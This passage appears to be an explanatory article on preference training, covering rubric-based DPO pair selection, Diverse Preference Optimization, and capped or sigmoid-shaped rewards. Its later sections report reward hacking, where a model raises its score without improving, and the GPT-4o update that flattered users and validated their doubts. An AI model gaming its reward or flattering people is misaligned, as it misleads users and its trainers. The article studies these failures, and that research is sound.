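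Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, do this for models that answer questions about images. For each question, they have strong AI models write a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria with weights from 1 to 3. Some criteria are essential to a sound answer and others cover helpful extras. The model being trained writes 32 responses, and an AI judge gives each one no credit, half credit or full credit on every criterion. A winner must get full credit on every essential criterion, except that it may get half credit on one. A loser must get no credit on at least one essential criterion or half credit on at least two. Their total scores must also differ by a minimum amount.

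If all 32 responses are good, no pair qualifies and the question drops out of the data. Two good condolence notes could never be paired as winner and loser under these rules unless the rubric listed something like an offer of help as essential, so the protection depends on the quality of the rubric.

The team trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct with DPO on pairs chosen this way, and separately on pairs chosen by coarser outcome signals, such as whether the final answer was right. The table shows accuracy on three sets of questions about diagrams, charts and science.

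| Training | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Pairs chosen by outcome | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Pairs chosen by rubric | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

The outcome-based pairs may have failed because of their winning responses, which can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Their losing responses have a definite flaw too, since their final answers are wrong, so the gap of almost 7 points between the two datasets isn't evidence that penalizing acceptable responses caused the worse result.

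Another experiment, on the team's own broader benchmark, tested the rules more directly. Dropping the requirements for both winners and losers lowered the average from 61.01 to 58.36, below the 59.48 the model scored before training. Yu and colleagues removed the two requirements together, so the drop could come from worse winners, better losers or both. It would be easy and informative to also test dropping only the requirement for losers. Using the pairs with the smallest permitted difference in score instead of the largest lowered performance by only about a point.

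### Picking winners because they are rare

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a quality threshold for a different purpose in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO). They want all high-reward responses to be about equally likely, and they object that standard training ignores responses with the same reward as the winner. They sample a pool of responses and score them with a reward model. They pick the rarest response near the top of the pool as the winner and the most common response near the bottom as the loser, then train as in DPO.

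A percentage, $\rho$, sets how far "near" extends as a share of the range between the lowest and highest scores, so the threshold depends on the pool. If four good responses score 8.8, 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1 and $\rho$ is 30%, the 9.1 wins and the 8.8 loses, as in DPO.

One experiment did have an absolute standard, because an output was valid if it had the right format. The model had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Ordinary DPO trained the model to prefer valid outputs to invalid ones. DivPO mostly trained it to prefer rare valid outputs to common valid ones, but some pairs had an invalid loser to maintain quality. In the online versions, the model generated new pairs throughout training.

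Lanchantin and colleagues measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid outputs in 10,000 tries. The last column of the table shows this ratio multiplied back into a count and averaged over the three attributes.

| Training | Valid outputs | Diversity | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,030 |
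| Online DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,440 |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

Both ordinary and online DPO reduced diversity by the paper's measure. Ordinary DPO still produced nearly twice as many different values as the untrained model, because far more of its outputs were valid. Online DPO produced fewer different values than the untrained model, despite having more than twice as many valid outputs.

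That result is evidence against the idea that requiring losers to be flawed is enough. Every loser in the online DPO run was invalid, so training never penalized an acceptable output for losing, but most of the alternatives still disappeared. A likely cause is that training repeatedly rewarded the valid outputs the model already tended to write.

DivPO succeeded by penalizing acceptable outputs, such as another use of the name Astrid, because they were common, which the flaw requirement forbids. In the online version, this penalty should correct itself, because a name that becomes rare is no longer likely to lose and can even start to win. An ordinary dataset has no such correction for acceptable outputs that lost.

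A more open-ended task was to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and 6.4% lower in quality, as scored by the reward model. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words with the same average score. When Llama wrote full stories from the two models' lists, DivPO's advantage in the number of different words shrank to 15%. Raising $\rho$ to 50% increased it to 30%, but the stories scored lower than those of the untrained model.

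### Rewards that level off

Rubrics can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the response's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that checklists of this kind clearly outperformed rewards based on a single overall rating. Checklists are useful for acceptable responses that lost a comparison because the total score has a maximum. Two notes that meet every criterion get the same reward, so training does not favor either one.

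Like most other scores, a rubric total can penalize an acceptable response for falling short of the maximum. Suppose a rubric for condolence notes gives a total of 8 points for mentioning the death, expressing sorrow and asking nothing of the reader, plus 1 for a personal memory and 1 for an offer of help. A long note that does all of this gets 10 out of 10, and a short note that meets only the first three criteria gets 8. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 and a beta of 0.1, the ideal model writes the long note 88% of the time if the two start out equally likely. A 55 to 45 preference among judges would produce the same split, even though the short note met every important criterion. Giving the same reward to every note that scores at least 8 would remove the penalty.

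A developer can make a reward level off by setting a pass mark or by putting the score through a curve such as $\sigma$, which flattens gradually. The table shows how strongly the ideal model would favor the first of two responses that start out equally likely, with beta at 0.1.

| Scores | Raw score | Score capped at 1 | Score passed through $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 4.0 (two excellent notes) | 148 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |
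| 1.5 and 1.0 (two good notes) | 148 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 1.5 and −3.0 (a good note and an insult) | 10<sup>19</sup> to 1 | 10<sup>17</sup> to 1 | 2,200 to 1 |

Both methods keep the good notes available and still make the insult rare. They need scores with a meaningful zero. Ordinary comparisons can't provide that zero, but adding an outside option could.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested limits on the reward as a way to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without getting better. Very high scores are often a symptom. Lowering the maximum reward reduced reward hacking substantially. Rewards that rose quickly at first and then flattened gradually worked best, while rewards that rose slowly at first and flattened abruptly led to reward hacking later in training.

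The most successful versions in that paper were *centered*, so that rewards are near zero when training begins. This helps the model learn quickly, because $\sigma$ is steepest at zero, but it replaces the absolute standard with the starting model's level. If that model typically writes notes worth 4.25, the two excellent notes move from the flat part of the curve to the steep part, and the preference for the better one grows from 1.07:1 to about 3.5:1. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would also undo much of the flattening, because it scales small differences back up. A hard cap still works after the division, because responses at the cap have exactly equal rewards.

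Some work on rubrics instead tries to extract finer distinctions. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that summing rubric scores can give the same reward to responses that meet different criteria. They use a statistical model from educational testing that treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about overall quality and gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses. With Qwen3.5-4B, their method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO across four benchmarks. Finer distinctions are useful when some responses are bad, but when all are good, they would add reward differences that lead training to make some good responses less likely.

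### What absolute labels cost

A tie or reject button adds little to the cost of a comparison, but rubrics are much more expensive. Yu and colleagues used several frontier models to draft the checklist and merge the drafts, then ran their judge three times on each of 32 responses, or 96 times per question. Yazdani and colleagues note that judging costs also rise with the number of criteria, and their method saves money by choosing which criteria to check.

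Absolute labels are only useful if the standard behind them stays fixed, but it can vary between raters and shift when the data is processed. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing a dataset in which judges rarely or often reject everything. If a developer discarded half of the rejections at random, every score would rise by $\log 2$, or 0.69, and a note that deserved −0.5 would count as acceptable. Removing all of the rejections, as HelpSteer2-Preference did with invalid pairs, leaves the zero point undefined again.

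A model can also learn to meet a standard without improving in the ways that matter. The survey describes reward hacking with rubrics as overfitting to a brittle checklist. In *Autorubric* (2026), reinforcement learning on rubric scores raised the average score on instruction-following tasks from 0.756 to 0.795, with the largest gains in style, phrasing and format. Some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. The model may not have been gaming the rubric, since format is easier to fix than knowledge, but a sum of points rewards easy gains as readily as hard ones. The improvement is also somewhat uncertain, because *Autorubric* used the same prompts to select the best version of the model and to evaluate it.

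Even when nobody games the threshold, a reward that levels off at adequate gives a model no incentive to write an excellent note instead of a passable one. Flaw requirements have a similar effect because they discard every prompt on which all the responses are good, including pairs the model could have learned from. Rho and Lee suggest that when judges almost never reject anything, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model may be enough to rank the responses. That is sensible for finding the best response, but it would remove the protection for acceptable losing responses when nearly all losing responses are judged acceptable.

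A well-known failure involving absolute labels is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are absolute labels because a user rates one response without seeing an alternative. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

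The episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs data did alone, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy.

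Still, the case shows that an absolute label can be wrong in a more damaging way than a comparison. If a user dislikes being told to apologize after an argument and clicks thumbs-down, the data record good advice as a bad response. If the same advice had lost a comparison, the label would have recorded only that the user preferred another response.
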